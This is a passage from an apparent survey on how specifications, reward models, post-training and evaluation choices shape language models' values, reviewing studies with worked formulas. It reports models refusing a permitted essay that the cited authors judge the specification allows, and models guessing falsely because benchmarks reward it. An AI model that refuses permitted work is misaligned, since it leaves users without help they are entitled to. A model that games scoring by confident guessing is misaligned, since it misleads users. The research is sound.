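Even long and detailed documents leave such conflicts unresolved. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for them by drawing 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then used language models to write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph that promises a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, without any caveats.

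Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. For each value, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored the models' answers on it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, taking the larger figure of the two values. Because a standard deviation can't exceed half the range, a figure of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

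Different companies train on different documents, so disagreement between their models is weak evidence of gaps in any one document. Disagreement among the five OpenAI models in the study is more informative because one published specification covers them all. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 requests at random and another 1,000 on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer complied with the specification. In the table, answers the judges found ambiguous count as noncompliant.

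| OpenAI models' answers | Random requests | Strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some don't | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the requests on which no model complies with the specification. If five quite different answers all violate a specification, the specification may contradict itself. For example, OpenAI's specification instructs models to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricts dangerous information. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone who wants to cause harm, a judge can fault both helping and refusing.

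The specification most clearly underdetermines behaviour where all five models comply with it but still respond differently. In one case, a user in danger asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the models refuse to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggest other ways to stay safe. Most people would prefer an answer with those suggestions, but the specification permits both, so something else must explain the difference between the models.

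In the largest group, the judges thought that the text favoured certain answers and that some models didn't comply with it. This could be a failure of training rather than a flaw in the specification. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign of a possible gap in the specification, but it isn't proof of one.

However, the judges' own readings are uncertain, since any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 graded the answer as compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude Sonnet 4 graded it as a violation of the accuracy requirement because it left out well-established theories. Both readings are defensible. The same problem affects training, because developers often use language models to grade answers against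 a written specification. When a passage is ambiguous, the grader still gives a definite reward based on its own reading.

Agreement among models doesn't prove that a text is clear either. The OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think these refusals violate the specification, which allows users to request arguments from any point on the spectrum of opinion and includes a similar example about a tobacco company. If they are right, the models all learned to refuse from something other than the specification's instructions on that point.

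*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges whose precedents support several rules equally well. A judge in that position has to rely on other considerations, such as justice or public policy, which carry more weight the less a new case resembles the old ones. But a judge also gives reasons, and the decision becomes a precedent for later cases. When a language model resolves an ambiguity in a conversation, its answer normally binds no one, and another model trained on the same document may resolve it differently.

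Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers use contested requests to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. These additions would serve as something like case law for the specification. Future models would still receive requests that the examples don't cover, and their answers to those would depend partly on their other training and on the base model.

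## How much of a model's values the specification supplies

Earlier training affects a model's answers even when a written specification clearly favours one, because post-training adjusts a model that already has tendencies. Researchers can separate the effect of earlier training from that of the specification by post-training different starting models with the same specification, or the same starting model with different specifications.

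### One reward and two starting models

As in the earlier example of equally beneficial answers, ideal post-training reweights the starting policy $\pi_0$ by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Taking logarithms for two answers $y$ and $y'$ separates the two influences:

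$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\beta}.$$

The first term on the right comes from earlier training and the second from the reward.

For example, two models might start out keeping a promise 90% and 10% of the time, then train on the same reward for keeping it.

| Extra reward for keeping the promise | Odds multiplied by | First model keeps it | Second model keeps it |
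|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.1β | 3 | 96% | 25% |
| 2.2β | 9 | 99% | 50% |
| 4.4β | 81 | 99.9% | 90% |

In every row, the first model's odds of keeping the promise are 81 times the second's. The probabilities get closer as the reward grows, but in the last row the first model still breaks only about one promise in 730, while the second breaks one in ten.

An extra reward of 1.1β raises the first model's rate by 6 percentage points and the second's by 15, so the specification doesn't supply a fixed percentage of a model's values.

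The formula also treats the reward as coming from outside the model. That is true of a hand-written rule, but a reward model is usually built from a language model, so earlier training can affect both terms.

### What reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* investigates this with *exhaustive token search*. The researchers ask a question that calls for a one-word answer, have a reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the scores. The result therefore doesn't depend on which answers the researchers thought to try.

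In an earlier study by the same researchers, reward models scored possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across ten leading reward models, the base model explained just over a quarter of the variance in the differences between their token rankings.

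The newer study put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models from a public leaderboard, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers grouped the answers using a psychologists' dictionary of words for *agency*, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

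When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. If the models merely gave certain words high scores regardless of the question, the differences would not have reversed. The differences are medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning the averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

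On average, both the Gemma and Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was wider for Gemma. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The researchers also found differences with a second dictionary, which covers moral words. On the positive questions, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they are weaker evidence that the models' values differ.

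Comparing these ten models isn't enough to establish the cause, because their developers used different training data and the models differ in size. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models, and then trained their own reward models.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

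The researchers first measured how likely a small Llama model and a small Gemma model were to answer with each agency or communion noun. The pattern matched that of the reward models, both in versions trained to follow instructions and in versions that had only been pretrained.

For a broader search, they ran the reweighting formula backwards. If two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ give some probability to the same answers, then some reward would turn the first into the second:

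$$r_{1 \to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The difference between Gemma and Llama can therefore be treated as a reward model in its own right, and searched token by token.

In practice, this ratio gives extreme scores to junk. A token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-7}$ in the other has a log ratio of 11.5, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers corrected for this with a *mixture-weighted log-ratio*. If $p$ and $q$ are a token's probabilities in the first and second models, its score is

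$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

The junk token now scores about 0.0000006. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has a log ratio of only 1.6 but scores 0.48, so it ranks far above the junk token.

To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the positive questions with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared the copy with the original on questions they had held back. When they kept the prompt format used in training, the ten highest-scoring tokens were those ten words. Several other measures also passed this test, but the researchers preferred this one partly because swapping the two models reverses the ranking.

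They applied it to every pairing of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, using the "greatest thing ever" question. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. The gap tended to widen with model size. These comparisons rest on one question, but the search covered about 85,000 tokens and did not single out "Freedom" or "Love" in advance.

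### How much preference data removes the difference

In the controlled runs, the researchers trained reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical settings and comparisons. The two reward models' scores for agency words such as "choice" and communion words such as "families" differed most at the start. The difference narrowed over the first few thousand steps, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the narrowing stopped about a third of the way through training, before the scores matched.

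The researchers also varied the amount of data, from 13,000 comparisons to 106,000. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the quantity mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. That was not enough for every model. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained at the largest quantity tested. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

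The experiments varied the source and number of comparisons, but not how often the comparisons depended on agency or communion. If few of them did, most of the data was not directly relevant to the difference, and a smaller, better-targeted set might have removed it sooner.

An inherited bias of this kind can enter an assistant's training twice, through the starting model and through the reward model. Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and a reward model built on the same base gives "Love" an extra 1.1β of reward, where β is the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting model. The tuned model's odds are then about nine to one in favor of "Love", even if no rater ever expressed a preference between the two. A stronger penalty would reduce the reward model's effect but preserve the starting model's.

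### Fine-tuning first, preferences second

Assistants usually go through supervised fine-tuning before preference optimisation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how each stage changes the opinions a model expresses. They started from four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies throughout training. They asked each copy 550 questions, five times each, on 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%.

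Fine-tuning used two popular datasets, neither of which is meant to teach values. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by a language model, and 67% of its relevant answers are supportive. On immigration, fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of this change came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed that of a neutral one.

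The next stage was preference optimisation, using three methods on two widely used sets of comparisons. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains a reward model, then trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus the usual penalty. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses no reward model and adjusts the policy until its probabilities, relative to the starting model's, account for the comparisons. *Simple preference optimisation* (SimPO) also uses no reward model, but it does not use the starting model's probabilities either, and it mostly stops adjusting the policy once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

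Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes little or no change in values. That conclusion fits their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but it is too strong for some of their other results. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had added on immigration.

They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. They call the missing contrast a *value gap*. A Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, so it cannot learn whether neutrality is good from a thousand comparisons between pairs of neutral answers.

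To test the explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a wide gap between paired answers. For each of 9,453 prompts, a language model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers labeled the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. Both versions contained the same texts, so any difference between the trained models had to come from the preference labels.

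The outcome depended on the method. PPO changed support for immigration by 0.00 when the labels favoured it and by −0.02 when they opposed it. DPO raised support by 0.53 when the labels favoured it. When they favoured opposition, which the fine-tuned model seldom expressed, DPO moved the model towards opposition but didn't make it the main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15. A wide gap can therefore override some of what fine-tuning set, but the paper's conclusion that preference optimisation can override these priors is stronger than its results on opposition justify.

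PPO's failure is the most informative result because the labels were about as clear as they could be. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty, and found that a smaller $\beta$ allowed larger changes, as expected. For DPO, they report that a larger $\beta$ allowed larger changes. This contradicts the formula for a fully trained model, so their DPO runs may have stopped well short of the ideal solution.

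### Mixing the opinions of two groups

A later study, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), controlled the specification more tightly. It used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, chosen because the most common answers differed between the two groups in one of three pairs. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), people with more and less education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). The researchers split the questions in half, trained on 25 rewordings of each question in one half, and tested on the other.

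They then varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways, each starting with supervised fine-tuning. Besides DPO, they used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which a model produces several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt.

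Suppose a model gives the first group's answer on $n_1$ questions and the second group's answer on $n_2$. Its *agreement score* is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. If 60% of the training examples favour the first group and the score is 0.75, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. A negative amplification means that the score is lower than the first group's share of the training examples.

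The table averages the amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. The last column comes from a separate experiment on political party. In that experiment, the researchers gave models eleven different initial leanings, from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and looked for a final training mixture that would bring each model back to an even balance.

| Training path | Amplification, trained questions | Amplification, new questions | Leanings no mixture could balance, out of 11 (Llama, Qwen, OLMo) |
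|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15 | −5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +17 | −7 | at most 2 each |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +9 | −8 | at most 2 each |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 | 4, 5, 8 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 | 3, 7, 0 |

On questions it had trained on, a model usually favoured the majority answer more strongly than its data did. On new questions it still moved towards the majority in its data, but less. The specification therefore had more influence over the cases it covered than over new ones, where generalisation matters.

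Part of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored answers. If a model learns to give the first group's answer with 60% probability on every question, and the evaluation counts only the most probable answer, the model will appear to side with the first group every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all after fine-tuning alone, but didn't disappear.

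### Why the starting point survives some methods

A second round of supervised fine-tuning could balance every model, however extreme its leaning, when each side made up 40% to 60% of the answers in the training mixture. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, and reversing a strong leaning required a clear majority of opposing answers.

The objectives of the two methods explain the contrast. Take one question with two possible answers, and let a fraction $p$ of the examples favour the first. Fully trained supervised fine-tuning reproduces the data, so the odds of the first answer become

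$$\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the starting model drops out. For DPO, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With balanced data, the second factor is 1, so the starting odds don't change. Comparisons specify how far and in which direction the model should move, rather than where it should end up, as supervised examples do.

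The exponent also explains why DPO amplifies preferences so strongly. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If 60% of comparisons favour an answer, its odds are multiplied by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a model that starts undecided should end up giving that answer 98% of the time. A model that starts at 99 to one against an answer reaches even odds only if about 61% of comparisons favour it. Real runs stop before they reach these values, but the results move in the predicted direction.

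Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without any penalty for leaving the starting model, but the starting model's leanings still survived, probably because GRPO learns only from answers the model produces. Their models produced eight answers per prompt. If a model picks the same option 99% of the time, all eight will agree in about 92% of cases. Their rewards are then nearly equal, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. An answer that a model never produces can't earn a reward, so a strong enough leaning works much like a hard bias, even though nothing in the specification excludes the other answer. DPO tends to make a model very confident, which may be why GRPO after DPO left the most leanings in place on two of the three models.

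The starting model also affected the results when Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with versions of the three models that others had already trained to follow instructions. The average agreement scores differed from those of the original runs by only 0.02 after supervised fine-tuning, but by more after DPO or GRPO.

Two models with the same final score can also differ in how easily that score changes. Liu and colleagues halved the changes that the last training stage had made to models' weights. About 1% of answers switched to the Republican position in models that had leaned Democratic through both training stages, compared with 59% in models that training had turned from Republican to Democratic.

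A serious weakness of the study is that the effect of the training mixture usually reversed when the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order. The models had apparently learned in part to choose high or low option numbers rather than to hold an opinion. The results are good evidence about which training methods preserve a learned tendency, but much weaker evidence about values. They also can't show what pretraining contributed, because the base models chose the first option on at least 95% of questions.

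### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies find that supervised fine-tuning readily changes the views a model expresses, and that DPO strengthens a leaning more easily than it reverses one. They also largely agree about the effect of preference data when the datasets are comparable. Bhatia and colleagues found that common preference datasets changed little, whereas Liu and colleagues produced large shifts with DPO. But every comparison in Liu and colleagues' study set one group's answer against the other's, so there was always a value gap between the two answers. Their results are best compared with those from Bhatia and colleagues' artificial dataset.

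The conflict over reinforcement learning is harder to resolve. PPO hardly moved the models in the earlier study, even with clear labels, while GRPO moved most models a long way in the later one. The penalty is the obvious explanation, since only the earlier study used one, but the studies also used different algorithms and tests, with free-form answers in one and option numbers in the other. Running PPO and GRPO on the same questions, with and without the penalty, would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the algorithm.

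### Strong and weak specifications

A specification biases a model strongly when developers turn it into finished answers and fine-tune the model on them. The four constitutions in the Mistral experiment were used this way, which may be why 1,000 examples per model were enough for large changes. With this method, the person or model that writes the answers also supplies values. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a larger model's answers to maths, general knowledge and common-sense questions. On average, the small models shifted slightly towards the larger model's political, educational or religious leaning, although none of the training questions asked for an opinion.

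A specification that works through comparisons or rewards strongly shapes a model's values only if three conditions hold. The answers it ranks must differ in the value concerned, the penalty for departing from the starting model must be weak enough for that difference to affect training, and the starting model must already produce the favoured answer often enough for training to reinforce it. Collecting more comparisons between answers that don't differ in that value won't displace the values a reward model inherited from its base model, though developers who know about an inherited bias may be able to remove it directly.

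The specification has the least influence on a model's values in matters it doesn't mention and in cases far from its examples, where developers are also least likely to notice the problem. It's uncertain how far this holds for the largest assistants, because none of these teams trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Larger companies can collect far more preference data, but the difference between Llama and Gemma was generally wider in the larger models, so model size alone probably won't make the starting point irrelevant.

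## How evaluations favour some values over others

Developers usually save several versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training, then test them and keep the best. They choose between datasets and training methods in much the same way. An evaluation can therefore affect a system's values even when it isn't used to train the system, because it helps determine which system developers release.

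### Choosing among trained models

Suppose a developer trains ten candidates on the two verdicts about benefit and promises, and each has an independent 20% chance of learning the benefit rule. If the evaluation ranks the benefit rule above the alternatives, the developer will release a model that follows it whenever at least one candidate has learned it. The probability of that is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

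Selection has raised the chance of getting a model with the benefit rule from 20% to 89% without changing any model's parameters. It can't produce a rule that no candidate has learned. But the developer may build the next batch of models with whichever dataset and method scored best, and after several rounds this has much the same effect as training on the score.

Developers routinely use evaluation scores to choose which version of a model to keep. For agents that work through a computer's command line, *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) keeps the checkpoint with the highest success rate on a set of validation tasks. *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (2026) freezes the rubric from the last round of training and uses it to rescore every saved checkpoint, so a bias in that rubric can affect both the training and the choice of checkpoint.

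The test used to select a system may also differ from its eventual use. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) compares models that simulate physical systems over many time steps. Five of the six training recipes it examined chose checkpoints by how accurately they predicted a single step, and the paper warns that benchmark results can reflect this choice of criterion as well as the model. An assistant chosen for its verdicts on single questions and then used in long conversations would have the same problem. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that choosing and scoring a checkpoint on the same questions can make it look better than it will be on new ones.

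Tests that mark answers only right or wrong favour guessing over admitting uncertainty, which can encourage false statements. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because developers optimise them for such tests. They recommend changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, rather than adding new tests for false statements. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is one half when $c = 1$. Choosing $c$ therefore requires a value judgment about how much worse a confident error is than an unhelpful "I don't know".

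It is less clear how strongly selection affects released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities once from nine benchmarks that it classed as ones AI companies optimise for, and once from ten others. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report them selectively. Nineteen benchmarks may be too few to reveal a modest effect, and the study was about ability rather than values. The claim that selection on moral tests changes the values of released models therefore still rests on argument rather than evidence, though the mechanism is simple.

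### A dilemma that splits raters 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of raters find an action acceptable and 40% find it unacceptable. An evaluator scores a model by checking whether its verdict matches that of one randomly drawn rater. A model that always answers "acceptable" expects to match 60% of the time. A model that answers in the raters' proportions expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If a share $p$ of raters accept the action and the model accepts it with probability $q$, the expected score is

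$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)q.$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, the score rises linearly with $q$, so always giving the majority answer is the best strategy, whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. If both models face the same raters on 100 dilemmas split 60 to 40, the majority model scores higher nearly nine times in ten. A developer who selects on this score will usually release the model that hides the disagreement among raters.

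Awarding different points for each kind of match wouldn't solve the problem. Any rule that compares one verdict with one rater gives an expected score that is linear in $q$, so answering in proportion can at best tie with always giving the same answer. For the same reason, a Markov reward can't make mixing rock, paper and scissors uniquely best.

To reverse the ranking, the evaluator needs the model's probabilities, which it can get by asking for them or by repeating the question many times. It can then use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. One such rule, the *Brier score*, penalises the squared gap between $q$ and the rater's verdict, counted as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The expected penalty is

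$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Measuring the gap between the model's proportion and the raters' proportion also reverses the ranking.

| Scoring rule | Always sides with the majority | Answers in proportion | Model selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with one random rater (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.52 | majority |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.24 | proportional |
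| Gap between proportions (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0 | proportional |

The proportional model also has faults. Someone who asks it once gets a single verdict, which will be the minority's 40% of the time, and no hint that people disagree. An answer explaining that opinion is divided and why would be more useful, but a test that accepts only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" can't give credit for it. The two rules that favour the proportional model also treat the raters' split as the right answer, so if 40% of raters held a cruel view, the winning model would express it 40% of the time.

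In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used the gap between proportions to test real models. They took dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, had a language model rewrite them, and kept the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They then asked each model for the same number of verdicts.

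OpenAI's models did best individually, with an average gap of 0.25. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, their gap rose to about 0.34, and even the best models often gave one verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Part of this gap is sampling noise, because with 32 verdicts on each side, even a model that matched people perfectly would show a gap of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma. The rest roughly fits the 60-to-40 example, since a model that always sided with the majority would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when only 55% do. But the study can't show that selection caused the models to favour one verdict, since pretraining or fine-tuning could also have done so.

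The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values drawn from human answers, the match with human judgments improved by 64.3%, so some of the narrowness seems to be a default rather than an inability to use other values.

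### Forced choices and open answers

The answers a test permits also affect which models it can distinguish. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes a pilot study of altruism in which each scenario had a selfish, a generous and a balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time, so the results gave no basis for selecting one model over another. The researchers then removed that option and required models to answer "A" or "B" in 17 scenarios, three times each. One scenario asks whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all.

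The revised test can separate models only by what they do when the compromise they all preferred is unavailable. A developer who used it to select a model would be selecting on how models respond to all-or-nothing choices, even if users could nearly always compromise. This is a hard bias in the evaluation, because no score can reflect a preference for balance.

Researchers disagree about how forced choices affect results in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews conflicting findings. In one study, models' answers to survey questions moved towards random choice once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural alignment effects became stronger without closed choices. A third found models fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. For one multiple-choice benchmark, researchers checked six free-text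 answers from GPT-4 and found that five favoured neither side.

These studies used different questions and different models, so they don't establish which format is more accurate, and there may be no general answer. An assistant that gives advice writes free text, so an open-ended test resembles its work more closely. An agent deciding whether to send an email faces something closer to a forced choice. Wording matters in both formats. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) collects several preferences about each dilemma because a single phrasing can hide inconsistent answers.

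Open-ended tests let a model express more than forced-choice tests do, but someone has to grade the answers, so the results depend more on the grader's rubric.

### Whether a moral benchmark needs a right answer

Some philosophers object to moral benchmarks altogether. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a model's outputs with a ground truth.
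2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs a ground truth about which decisions are morally right, and researchers must be able to know it.
3. Such a ground truth exists only if *moral realism* is true. This is the view that there are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
4. Moral realism is contested, so researchers aren't entitled to assume it.
5. Researchers therefore aren't entitled to assume that they can benchmark ethics.

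To support the fourth premise, they point to emotivists, who think moral claims express attitudes rather than state facts, and error theorists, who think all moral claims are false. They also deny that surveys could supply the ground truth. The Moral Machine experiment, an online game, collected nearly 40 million decisions about which people a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Those data describe what people say they would choose, but it doesn't follow that a car ought to choose the same.

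LaCroix and Luccioni go further and conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible. They argue that this holds even if moral realism is true, because the world contains an unlimited number of rare situations, no dataset can represent them all, and errors in some of them could be disastrous.

The argument about rare situations is too broad, since it applies equally to driving tests and medical examinations. It is a good reason not to certify a system as ethical on the basis of its score, but a test can be informative without covering everything. The third premise is also doubtful. An examination in French law has right answers, although French law is a human creation, and a test could likewise have right answers about what a given moral theory implies. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this obliges researchers to say whose values they mean. Many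 benchmarks could meet that requirement with a more modest name and a description of their raters.

LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that comparing dilemmas should lead to a conditional conclusion, of the form "if your intuitions are these, then this principle explains them." In the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 while writing about abortion, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In a variant, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the person, and philosophers compare the two cases to find out what explains the difference.

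A benchmark item needs a correct answer, but moral dilemmas have none "by design". LaCroix therefore calls their use as benchmarks a category mistake, meaning that researchers treat one kind of thing as if it were another.

The premise about design is weaker than it looks, because a philosopher's purpose in writing a case doesn't settle whether it has a correct answer. A utilitarian thinks both trolley cases have one. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if we had established that utilitarianism was correct. If using dilemmas as tests were really a category mistake, they couldn't serve as tests even then. The objection therefore seems to be that nobody has shown which answers are right.

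LaCroix also considers a reply from people who reject moral realism. If there are no moral facts, they argue, human responses are the closest available standard, so the Moral Machine data are the right tool. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it does not answer his objection, which is that researchers often present facts about opinion as facts about ethics, and measured opinion gradually replaces the concept of ethics. A developer who uses survey data to pick the "most ethical" model will therefore get the one whose answers are most conventional.

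### Testing agreement, consistency or reasoning

A test of agreement with people doesn't need moral facts, as long as its designers describe it as a test of agreement and say which people they asked. Russo and colleagues' test is of this kind, and its standard is the opinion of Reddit users who chose to comment.

Consistency is another possible standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes the geometric mean of an agent's scores on four properties. Superficial changes to a scenario shouldn't alter the agent's verdict. As the stakes rise, the verdict may change once but shouldn't switch back and forth. Repeated trials shouldn't split evenly between the options. The agent also shouldn't choose an option when another permitted one is strictly better.

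The test isn't neutral, even though it doesn't require a view about which verdicts are right. It treats a model that accepts an action half the time as unreliable. On a dilemma that divides people evenly, a test that compares the model's proportion of verdicts with people's would give the same model a perfect score, so the two tests would select opposite models. The rule about strictly better options also depends on a list of what makes an option better. If the list includes benefit but not promises, keeping a promise looks like a clear mistake whenever breaking it would bring slightly more benefit.

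Some tests grade a model's reasoning. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a language model judges whether a response meets it. A typical criterion is that the response identifies a relevant consideration or explains how it weighs one consideration against another.

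The researchers wanted the criteria to favour neither side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning towards a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group argued for the opposite conclusion. The groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly, but this comparison can't establish neutrality. Even if every rubric strongly favoured the more beneficial action, the averages would still be nearly equal, because random assignment would have each group argue for that action about half the time. A better test would sort the essays by the kind of conclusion they defend, or measure the score difference within each case.

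The *MoReBench* results also show how a scoring rule can decide which model ranks highest. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet criteria, so the researchers calculated a second score by multiplying the first by 1,000 and dividing by the average length in characters. Across five families of models tested in several sizes, the largest model was never the best in its family on the original score, but it was the best in four families after the length correction. The responses and rubrics hadn't changed, but a developer using the second score to choose a model size would usually have chosen differently.

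Under *MoReBench*'s own instructions, a criterion should fit most good responses rather than a particular line of argument. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had one language model check 11,450 criteria against this requirement and another review its changes. The models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

They conclude that models are better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. That may be true, but looser criteria are easier to meet, so higher scores alone don't show which version is more accurate. When selecting a model, the ranking matters more than the scores themselves. The top three models were the same under both versions, but GPT-5.4 rose from ninth to fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from sixth to tenth.

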